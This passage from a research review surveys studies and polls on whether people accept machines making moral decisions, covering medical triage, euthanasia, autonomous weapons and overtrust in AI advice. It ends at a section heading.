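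Three further studies varied how well the deciders performed on these qualities. In one, with 371 people, preferences shifted in favour of the program once it was better than average. In the other two, with 181 and 378 people, participants compared a program directly with a member of staff and again preferred the program when it did better. The effect was strongest for the qualities people already associated with programs.

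People noticed that the program lacked feeling but still preferred it when it seemed fairer or more accurate, which conflicts with the idea that a decider must have a full mind. In earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues (2019), summarised by Rolison and colleagues, participants preferred a physician's assessment even when a program performed equally well or better, partly because they thought a program would overlook what was unique about them. The triage studies described performance on each quality separately, including bias, which may have addressed more of people's doubts than a single accuracy figure. A real program might not match that description, since a system that learns from past decisions can reproduce their biases.

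In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 people in the UK. Of these, 69.2% found AI at least slightly acceptable for allocating donor livers, compared with 84.3% for AI in medicine generally. The researchers left out a human alternative to avoid biasing the answers against AI, and they acknowledge that this may have made the answers more positive.

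The question about acceptability also didn't specify the AI's role. In a separate question, 87.2% agreed that a transplant committee should be able to override the AI's decision, so many of the 69.2% who found the AI acceptable were probably accepting one that humans could overrule.

Most respondents thought AI would be less biased (82%) and more consistent (89%) than humans, but less likely to consider the nuances of a case (73.3%). When they divided 100 points among five qualities of a decider, they gave the most to accuracy and the least to empathy. Yet 61.6% thought AI would dehumanise healthcare, and this belief was the strongest predictor of finding AI unacceptable. Their stated priorities don't seem to account for all their objections.

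The survey included a true experiment in which half the respondents read that a committee would allocate the livers and half that an AI would. Both groups rated which of 13 factors should count, and they gave nearly the same answers, favouring urgency, likelihood of survival and years of life gained. Transplant units already rely heavily on formulas to allocate livers. Since the early 2000s, many have ranked patients with a score based on three blood tests, and the current UK score uses 28 characteristics of the donor and recipient. Using AI to allocate livers would extend an existing practice more than using it in surgery or parole decisions would.

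### Ending life support and continuing it

In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues asked people to judge a decision that had already been made, whereas most of these studies asked who should decide. They ran eight experiments with 5,837 people in total. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human doctor or a robot doctor concludes that he will probably never regain consciousness, and then either turns off his life support or keeps it on. Participants rated their moral approval of the decision from 1 to 7.

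Among 628 English speakers, approval for turning off life support was 0.76 points higher when a human did it than when a robot did. Approval for keeping it on did not differ significantly. In a Czech sample of 301, the gap was 0.52 points, again only for turning it off. Participants therefore approved less of the robot for making the choice they generally preferred.

Laakasuo and colleagues see this as a problem for the mind-perception explanation, because if people objected to machines making moral decisions for lack of a mind, they should disapprove whichever way the machine decided. Bigman and Gray could reply that they asked about the decider, not the decision, and Laakasuo and colleagues do treat the two effects as separate. Still, a theory of why people don't want machines to make moral decisions should also explain why they sometimes accept the outcome.

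A possible explanation, which the paper credits to a reviewer, is that only one of the two errors can be corrected. A hospital that wrongly keeps Andy alive can reconsider next month, but it can't undo his death. People who are less sure of a robot's prognosis might therefore want it to keep him alive.

An experiment with 1,089 people supports this only partly. Laakasuo and colleagues described each doctor as either precise and admired by colleagues or incompetent and prone to mistakes. When both the human and the robot doctor were described as highly competent, the gap between them for turning off life support fell to 0.15 points and was no longer significant. But a gap of 0.47 points appeared for keeping it on, which caution about irreversible errors would not predict.

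People still approved less when the machine only gave advice. In three experiments, one doctor or AI recommended turning off life support and a second doctor or AI made the decision. Approval was highest when both were human. In the Finnish sample of 285 people, approval of the all-human team was 0.57 points higher than the average for two other teams, one with an AI adviser and a human decider and one entirely automated. In an English-speaking sample of 401, the difference was 0.77 points. In the third experiment, with 1,154 people, approval again fell as machines took over more of the process, but only for decisions to turn life support off.

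This complicates the finding that 64 of 100 people wanted Dr Jones to have HealthComp's advice. Those people chose before anyone knew what the machine would recommend, and they might feel differently about a particular death that followed from its recommendation.

The results are less clear for patients who are awake. In one experiment, 830 people judged a scenario in which a terminally ill patient who was struggling to breathe repeatedly asked to die. The doctor, either a human or a machine, withheld a respirator, withdrew one, gave a dangerous treatment for pain, or sedated the patient to cause death. Overall, approval was 0.43 points higher for the human than for the machine. The gap was significant for every action except withdrawing the respirator, where it was 0.29 points.

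The University of Turku's press release on AlphaGalileo, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*, reports that this difference disappeared when the patient was awake and requested euthanasia, "for example, by lethal injection". The paper makes a similar claim in its abstract, but its figures show a significant gap when the doctor deliberately caused death with drugs. For the respirator, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.70, so the true gap could be nearly as large as in the coma story. The researchers dropped one of their six approval questions after it produced odd results, and they call all the experiments exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently. Lower approval of AIs than of humans for ending a comatose patient's life support has appeared in several samples and three languages, but the exception for conscious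 patients needs a new test.

In their last experiment, which had no human decider, 1,097 people each rated an AI that had a past accuracy between 77% and 97% and either could or could not explain its method. On a seven-point scale, being explainable added 0.21 points of approval, and each percentage point of accuracy added about 0.02. The researchers estimated that 12 more percentage points of accuracy would make up for the missing explanation. Accuracy can therefore matter even when people see only one machine, but an improvement of 20 percentage points adds only about 0.4 points of approval. Bigman and Gray had roughly 100 people in each group and could easily have missed an effect that small.

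### Applying rules and making judgements

Some experiments find a preference for machines. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish making a moral decision from enforcing one that others have made. For example, a company with a rule against buying from suppliers that use forced labour may need someone to check its suppliers. Across five studies, people evaluated AI more positively than humans in the enforcing role. The researchers attribute this to motives, since a human inspector might take a bribe or protect a sales target, while an AI has nothing to gain.

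These were business settings where nobody's life depended on a ruling, but the distinction may help explain why liver allocation seems more acceptable than surgery or sentencing. A program that ranks a waiting list by published criteria is closer to enforcing a rule, while one that decides whether to risk Jason's life has to weigh paralysis against death. No experiment here tested this directly, but researchers could do so by describing the same transplant program either as applying the committee's rules or as using its own judgement.

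Findings about courts are mixed. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes an experiment in which 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' decisions in important judicial matters. It also describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people found a human judge fairer than a robot judge in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. The two results may not conflict, because the first concerns usefulness and the second fairness.

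What the machine decides also matters outside hospitals and courts. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* summarises experiments in which people accepted a human nurse medicating a patient by force but objected when a robot did the same. They accepted both human and robot nurses disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. In a sea rescue, people judged a robot harshly if it left one innocent victim to save two drunk people who had caused the accident, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

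Results conflict more clearly in experiments with the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Malle and colleagues found that people considered the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human, while Komatsu and colleagues found no difference in how wrong it seemed. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* also reports no difference in permissibility in a first trolley experiment. The Debrief's *An ethical dilemma study explores peoples views on the morality of AI* appears to describe the same experiment, but reports that participants judged the human's decision more moral, whichever choice the human made. People's answers about the same story can evidently depend on whether they are asked if a decision is permissible or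 if it is moral.

People may also let a machine influence a moral judgement that they wouldn't let it make. Wolff's doctoral dissertation found that moral advice from AI was as persuasive as advice from a human, including in a set of twenty everyday dilemmas. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations that came with reasons swayed participants about as much as social pressure from other people did, while recommendations without reasons had less influence. The paper acknowledges that the study needs repeating with a larger and more varied sample. Medical Economics reports that people who agreed with an AI's moral advice still expected to disagree with it in future.

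### Who answers, and about whom

Bigman and Gray's participants were American and Canadian volunteers who were paid 20 or 30 cents each in most of the studies. Laakasuo and colleagues recruited mainly through Prolific, another website for paid studies, and found some of their Czech participants at science-fiction conventions and in online fan groups. The average ratings therefore can't represent a whole country, and the gap could also be larger or smaller among people who are older, less educated or rarely online. Replications in Czech and Finnish help, but they don't show how people would answer in Japan, where familiarity with robots might make people more accepting, as Bigman and Gray suggest.

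The participants also had nothing at stake. Bigman and Gray ask whether people would feel differently if their own child were the patient, without predicting how. Longoni and colleagues found less resistance to medical programs when the patient was an average person than when it was the participant, so stories about strangers may understate the aversion. *For Me or Against Me?* found that whether a decision favoured the participant affected how fair an AI seemed compared with a human. A parent may therefore judge the program very differently depending on whether their child has just gained or lost a place on a waiting list.

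Stories also remove much of the uncertainty that makes these decisions difficult. Participants are told that an operation has exactly a 5% risk, or that HealthComp succeeds 95% of the time, and they have no reason to ask who calculated the figure or whether it applies to this patient. A family in a hospital would have to trust such a figure, which would probably come from the institution that bought the program.

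## Polls and survey experiments on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Public opinion about these weapons matters in law as well as in politics. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, encourages states to consider the "dictates of the public conscience" about conduct that no treaty yet covers. Campaigners for a ban argue that a weapon most people reject would violate the clause, so they use polls as evidence and have paid for several.

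### The campaigners' polls

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the main series of polls on autonomous weapons from the market research company Ipsos. In January 2017, 56% of respondents opposed using these weapons in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019) reports that 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposed them in December 2018. The third survey reached 20,505 adults in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021. Again 61% opposed the weapons, while 21% supported them, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

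India was the only country with a majority in favour of autonomous weapons (56%), and opposition was strongest in Sweden (76%). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots highlighted majorities against the weapons in five countries that were developing them, but these majorities were fairly small, from 58% in Russia to 53% in China and Israel. In ten countries, including India, China and Russia, the samples were more urban, educated or affluent than the population, so India's result may not hold for the whole country.

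Ipsos began the question by saying that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of autonomous weapons. It then contrasted them with current drones, "where humans select and attack targets". Both statements were accurate, and Ipsos avoided the phrase "killer robots". But the wording presented the weapons as a moral issue and drew attention to the lack of human control, without mentioning any possible benefit. It also left out civilian deaths and malfunctions, so it was far less slanted than it could have been.

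YouGov conducted the campaign's 2019 poll in ten European countries, asking respondents whether their country should "work towards an international ban". According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 73% said it should. The question, quoted in full in Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019), did not mention rules weaker than a ban or cover what should happen if other countries refused to join.

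### Rivals, human approval and AI companies

In Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with US competitiveness in technology, 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). When respondents considered other nations developing them first, 53% supported US development and 32% opposed it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025) noted that this echoes how US defence officials describe competition with China. Whether a survey asks about rivals probably depends on who runs it, since a group worried about competitiveness is more likely to include them than a campaigner for a ban.

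*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 poll in which support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were doing the same. The paper's own surveys, of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, found that people more familiar with AI were more supportive of autonomous cars, surgery and cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons.

In March 2026, the advocacy group ARI had Morning Consult ask 2,200 US adults whether a human operator should have to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill. ARI reports that 53% said definitely, 20% said probably and 12% said no. The question didn't mention any drawback of waiting for approval, such as a slower response to an incoming attack. ARI was not neutral, since one of its vice-presidents had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic,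 an AI company that had refused to allow certain military uses of its models.

That dispute prompted several more polls. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) recounts that in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic insisted that the military not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

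On 25 February, Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. According to ITIF (2026), 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including by banning it for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Another 29% thought companies should have to give the military full access "to ensure national security". In early March, a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* found a similar lead for the companies, 44% to 25%. Change Research polled 1,541 registered voters that month and found that a plurality would let companies set limits.

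These results are weak evidence of whether people would let a machine decide to kill. The dispute covered surveillance as well as weapons, and the pollsters asked who should set the rules. Democrats in the YouGov poll favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. In another YouGov survey, 77% of Republicans trusted the military to use technology responsibly, compared with 47% of Democrats. Republicans who want the Pentagon to set the rules may still want an officer to approve every strike.

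Outside the United States, the most detailed recent evidence comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, the lowest rating went to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Yet its average was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the middle as 3.5 at one point, but on this scale it is 4.)

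Seven of the nine countries also took part in the 2020 Ipsos survey, in which opponents outnumbered supporters in all seven. Views may have softened during the war in Ukraine, but the questions differed so much that wording could account for the whole change. Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system that attacks "enemy units", while the campaign's question described weapons that choose their own targets and mentioned a moral review.

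### Experiments on benefits and errors

Experiments can separate the effect of wording from a change in opinion over time. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz then repeated a version of her question, telling some participants that the weapons would protect US troops, some that they were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not more effective. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), he reported that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put them in breach of the Martens Clause.

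Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz had tested only circumstances that favour the weapons, and none in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also argued that a conscience is not disproved when some people give way under pressure. More people will approve of torture if a pollster tells them that it works and a bomb is ticking, but that doesn't make it acceptable to the public conscience. She pointed out that Horowitz's own participants opposed the weapons by 48% to 38% when given no added information.

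Horowitz replied that he had chosen favourable conditions because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed. If a description of the benefits had not changed their minds, that would have been strong evidence that their opposition was firm. He also acknowledged that he had used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit. His experiment shows that describing the benefits can change people's answers, but it doesn't show what they would think after a real debate, in which they would also hear about malfunctions.

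In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested how the risk to civilians affects people's choice between human-piloted and autonomous drones. In June 2022, they asked 999 US adults to imagine a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander suspects that a village contains a training camp and can send either a drone whose human pilot picks the target or a drone whose program does. Participants chose between the two. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about the risk of each drone mistaking civilians for insurgents. Some read nothing about it, while others read that the risk was equal, somewhat higher with the human pilot, or much higher with the human pilot.

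With no information, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other groups' results as odds ratios, which can be converted to approximate shares. The odds are the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't, so 7% corresponds to odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or 0.075. Learning that the risks were equal multiplied these odds by 2.01, to 0.151, which is a share of 0.151 ÷ 1.151, or about 13%.

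| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No information | – | 7% |
| Equal | 2.01 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher with the human pilot | 10.24 | about 61% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | 1.24 (not significant) | about 66% |

A separate survey of 300 people helps explain the first step. Given no information, they guessed on average that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the piloted one 37%, a gap of 18 points. Each point of perceived safety in the autonomous drone's favor multiplied people's odds of choosing it by 1.036. Removing an 18-point gap should multiply the odds by 1.036¹⁸, or about 1.9, close to the 2.01 in the experiment. The agreement may be partly luck, since the 2.01 was no longer statistically reliable after the researchers weighted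 the sample to match the population.

The same rule cannot explain the second step. By that rule, the autonomous drone would have to be about 66 points safer to multiply the odds by ten, but Rosendorf and his coauthors call the difference they described modest. Participants seem to have done more than adjust their estimates of risk. They may have found it hard to justify choosing a drone after reading that it endangered more civilians than the other.

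Bigman and Gray found a similar jump with their surgical program, but only when people saw its record alongside the doctor's. The drone experiment always showed both options. Participants could at first answer "neither", but then had to choose one, so someone who would have banned both drones still counts towards the 61%. If each participant had rated a single drone, the effect might have been much smaller.

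Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann later found similar effects in an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which counters the suspicion that the use of insurgents as the enemy in the Nigerian story had inflated support. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

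*AI on the Battlefield?* tested how competition from other countries affects opinion among 2,500 people in the United States. Support for autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them, but competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit military AI. A person can want no country to have these weapons and still not want their own country to be the only one without them, so Gallup's 53% probably includes people who would welcome a treaty.

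### A principle or a default

These results may mean that most people hold a firm principle that machines must not decide to kill, in which case we would expect them to refuse the autonomous drone however accurate it is. Alternatively, people may reject an unfamiliar weapon by default, partly because they assume it makes mistakes, and change their minds once somebody describes its benefits. If so, they should accept the drone once their doubts are answered.

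The drone experiment suggests that the public includes both people who object to autonomous weapons on principle and people whose support depends on the risk to civilians. About 7% of participants chose the autonomous drone when given no information about risk, and about 61% chose it when told it was somewhat safer for civilians. If the information put nobody off, roughly 54% would choose it only if it were safer. That figure probably overstates conditional support, because some of those people disliked both drones. The other 39% kept the human pilot despite the greater danger to civilians, and a much larger difference in risk did not reliably change their choice. This is consistent with an objection on principle, although some may have disbelieved or misread the figures.

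The reasons people give are a poor guide to which group they belong to. When Ipsos asked opponents in 2020 why they objected, 53% said the weapons would be "unaccountable". If that worry were decisive, telling participants in the drone experiment that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths should have helped, but it made no significant difference. Only 8 of the 216 participants who had read nothing about risk mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice in their own words.

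The assurance about officers may have been unconvincing. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and the assurance did not change this view. But people who held this view were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. Opponents seem to agree with accountability as a reason when a pollster offers it, but they don't seem to base their choice of drone on it.

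Some philosophers and lawyers also argue that a machine violates a person's dignity by killing them, because it treats a human being as a data point. A month after the drone experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the participants about related ideas, such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. Those who agreed more strongly with these ideas were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link was not significant among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone and being killed by the other.

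Many people object on moral grounds, but they express the objection more simply. In the Ipsos survey, 66% of opponents agreed that the weapons "cross a moral line", the most common reason, and 42% worried about technical failures. In the drone experiment, one participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", but doubts about accuracy were more common than moral objections. Most people who chose the piloted drone without information about risk cited such doubts. This difference may be partly because Ipsos asked about the weapons in general, while the experiment asked about one strike near civilians.

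Supporters' stated reasons are no more reliable. Good Authority reports that supporters in Carpenter's survey mostly hoped to save American lives, and that few mentioned foreign civilians. Yet in the drone experiment, where both options kept the troops out of danger, the danger to Nigerian villagers greatly changed the results.

Jungherr and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They then compared how strongly this and other attitudes predicted support for six military uses of AI, using coefficients that are comparable across scales (0 means no link). For all six uses combined, agreement with these statements had almost no link to support (−0.02). For the fully autonomous system alone, agreement predicted lower support (−0.17), but believing that AI benefits society predicted higher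 support much more strongly (0.74).

These figures may understate the principle. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use, which the researchers suggest could reflect fear of falling behind other countries. A more mundane explanation is that some people pick high numbers on every scale. That habit would make any two sets of answers look more positively related than they are, hiding part of any negative relationship.

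A moral principle can also be about consequences. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, sort attitudes by whether people hold them as a moral conviction and whether they concern the weapon's inherent nature or its results. In two US surveys, they found that moral conviction was common but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Someone who believes that an army must always use the weapon least likely to kill bystanders would reject an inaccurate autonomous drone but insist on an accurate one. Polls taken before and after the technology improved would show a change in that person's answer, even though the principle had stayed the same.

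Horowitz pointed out that people who dislike all weapons will also tell pollsters they oppose autonomous ones, so some of this opposition may not be about machines. The drone experiment largely avoids this problem because both drones fire a missile. Researchers at Cologne and Harvard have registered an experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, that would compare objections to autonomous weapons and AI judges among about 1,500 US adults. If people object to both equally strongly, dislike of weapons cannot be the main reason.

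## What people do when a machine advises or takes the task

In the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, only 7% of Americans chose the autonomous drone when they knew nothing about its accuracy. In another simulation, people decided whether to fire after hearing a robot's advice. When the advice contradicted their initial judgment, they usually changed their minds.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran this simulation with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and again with 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flash past for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde (~) for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After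 answering and rating their confidence from 0 to 100, they heard the robot's opinion. They could keep or change their answer, and then they either fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs. It couldn't process the photographs. The researchers had programmed it to agree half the time, whether the participant was right or wrong, and they never revealed which answers were correct.

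| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot disagreed, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. This was possible because there were only two answers to choose from. If a person is right 65% of the time and a robot contradicts them at random, the robot will be wrong in about 65% of those cases, and someone who always deferred to it would be right in only 35% of them. The robot's agreement was just as uninformative, but it raised people's confidence by about 16 points.

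The advice was worthless, so following it was overtrust, but it is less clear that participants were foolish to follow it. Holbrook and colleagues argue that people might have inferred the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, but someone who feels they are guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree about that often. Participants' average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task higher than their own, at 3.78 out of 5 compared with 2.85.

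A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, participants changed their minds no more often with a life-size robot that had a moving face and hands than with a projection of the same robot. Online, they changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 68.9% with a box-shaped machine that had the same voice and replies. When the box-shaped machine gave its verdicts only as text, the figure was 65.1%. The small increase over text alone seems to have come from conversation, not from the face. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer to robots more than to one another.

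### Keeping the simulation from becoming a game

Before the first round, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They urged participants to treat the simulation as if it were real, according to UC Merced's own account, *Study* (2024). They also explained that any enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians, which ruled out never firing as an easy option.

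Participants said afterwards that they had taken the task seriously, although the researchers had excluded anyone online who said otherwise. The participants' choices are better evidence, because in both experiments they were more reluctant to change a judgement from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The program showed an explosion after each missile, and a player who just wanted to see explosions would have had no reason for this reluctance.

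People gave way to the robot in most disagreements even though they had no points to win and had seen what a mistaken strike does, so heavy reliance on a machine doesn't require a playful setting. Without these precautions, play could have explained the deference, because a drone, a screen and imaginary victims can easily feel like a video game. Play might still increase reliance, but the experiments didn't test this, since no group did the same task as a game.

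### Advice on moral questions

People may be less willing to take a machine's word on a moral question than on a factual one, such as whether a photograph carried a tick. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, researchers in Moscow put 18 trolley-type dilemmas to 165 people. A control group answered alone. The other three groups first heard answers that, in 12 of the dilemmas, went against generally accepted moral norms. One group heard them from six people on a video call who posed as participants but worked for the researchers. The other two heard them from a synthetic voice that they took for an AI. It gave one group only the answers and the other a sentence or two of justification as well, such as an appeal to the number of lives saved.

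On the paper's conformity index, where a lower score means more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. Adding reasons made a large difference (d = 0.80). With only about 40 people in each group, the small gap between the AI with reasons and the human majority doesn't show that they are equally persuasive.

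The scoring is also unclear. The paper describes the index as the distance from "predicted" answers that came from the control group, but the scripted advice was meant to contradict that group's answers. Taken literally, a low score would then mean that people resisted the advice. The researchers presumably measured distance from the advice instead, but the result needs repeating with a clearer measure.

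Participants answered each question both aloud and privately in writing, and comparing the two doesn't depend on the index. In the human-majority group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. People apparently agreed with the human majority to avoid standing out, but didn't feel that pressure from a machine. One participant who had heard the bare answers asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" If the AI with reasons did influence people, it probably changed what they thought and not just what they said aloud.

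Those participants had only just met their adviser, but the 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had spent three months in a command-and-control exercise with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then imagined a war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would mean 4 million.

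The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths. Of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The same assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. About two-thirds of all the cadets finished with the answer they had started with, and nearly all the rest had become more protective of civilians.

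The similar percentages (49% and 48%) don't prove that robots and humans are equally persuasive. The human group had only 21 cadets, so the true share there could be from about 26% to 69%. There was also no group without an adviser, so some cadets may have changed their answer only because somebody asked them again. Still, the robot influenced the group, even though some members denied it any moral authority. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," but the paper doesn't report whether that cadet changed an answer.

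### Handing over a task that affects someone else

All these participants kept the final decision. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), participants could delegate it. At a German university, 149 people each solved ten visual logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would count. The experimenters drew one of the ten answers at random, and a third person received extra money only if it was correct. For 76 participants the substitute was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. Everyone saw a chart of the possible substitutes' errors before choosing.

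In the machine group, 56.2% delegated, compared with 46.1% in the human group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The participants therefore showed no aversion to the machine, even though someone else would bear the consequences of its mistakes. How well they thought they had done mattered more. Each additional error they believed they had made raised the odds of delegating by about 50%.

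The experiment also tested whether people are blamed less for a bad outcome if they delegated the task to a machine. Participants could raise or cut the pay of the person who had decided for them by up to €4, and they set the amounts in advance for each combination of decision and outcome. In the machine group, deciders received an average bonus of €0.85 when they had used their own work and got the puzzle wrong, and €1.30 when they had delegated to the machine and it failed. In the human group, the corresponding figures were €0.73 and €0.83, too close to distinguish.

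The evidence is thin for Feier and colleagues' conclusion that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person. The extra leniency for machine failures was the only one of four such comparisons to reach statistical significance, and it only just did (p = 0.041). The paper reports no test of whether this leniency was reliably larger than the leniency for human failures. Even failure earned a bonus on average, so "blame" here means a smaller reward.

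Military writers worry about the same incentive. An essay from the Modern War Institute argues that commanders who trust their own judgement and turn out to be wrong may look reckless, while those who follow an AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related fear that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care. In the German experiment, people did not delegate significantly more to the machine, even though they would have been judged less harshly for it. But a student there stood to gain only an extra 44 cents, much less than an officer facing an inquiry could gain from an excuse.

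### Soldiers, patients and the missing consequences

These laboratory experiments involved no real deaths, and their participants were students rather than officers. The absence of real deaths is no reason to dismiss these results while believing the vignette experiments in which people refused to let machines decide, since nobody died in those either. The use of students is a more serious limitation, because studies with military participants have found less deference to machines.

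In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

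In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, young members of the public switched to the AI's answer in about 18% of the trials when it was wrong, and the cadets in about 8%. Both groups followed the AI and the human analyst about equally often. The cadets paid more attention to quality, changing their answer nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%).

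Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the cadets also knew more about AI and did much better in the practice rounds (77% correct, against 52%). The public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The analysis adjusted for practice scores and AI background but could not isolate the effect of training.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it may overstate algorithm aversion. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected around nine in ten of its correct answers.

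*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, provides stronger evidence of aversion. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the system, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). More detailed information removed the difference. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), presents this as evidence against the widespread fear that soldiers will simply follow the machine.

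That conclusion is sound for this task, but the task in California was different. The Israeli participants decided whether to approve a strike, so doubting the machine meant holding fire. Holbrook's robot could advise withdrawing as well as firing. People may defer most when they have no way to check the machine's advice. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of the photograph to check the robot's advice against, while the West Point cadets had a guide. The Israelis became more accepting when they had more to examine.

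In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested 108 people on questions about planning meals for diabetes, a medical task that falls more to patients than to clinicians. Participants answered each question alone and then again after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When it was right, those who had first answered incorrectly corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42%). They followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. Doctors know more about the subject and might do better, but these results don't show whether they would.

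### Why approval can be low while reliance is high

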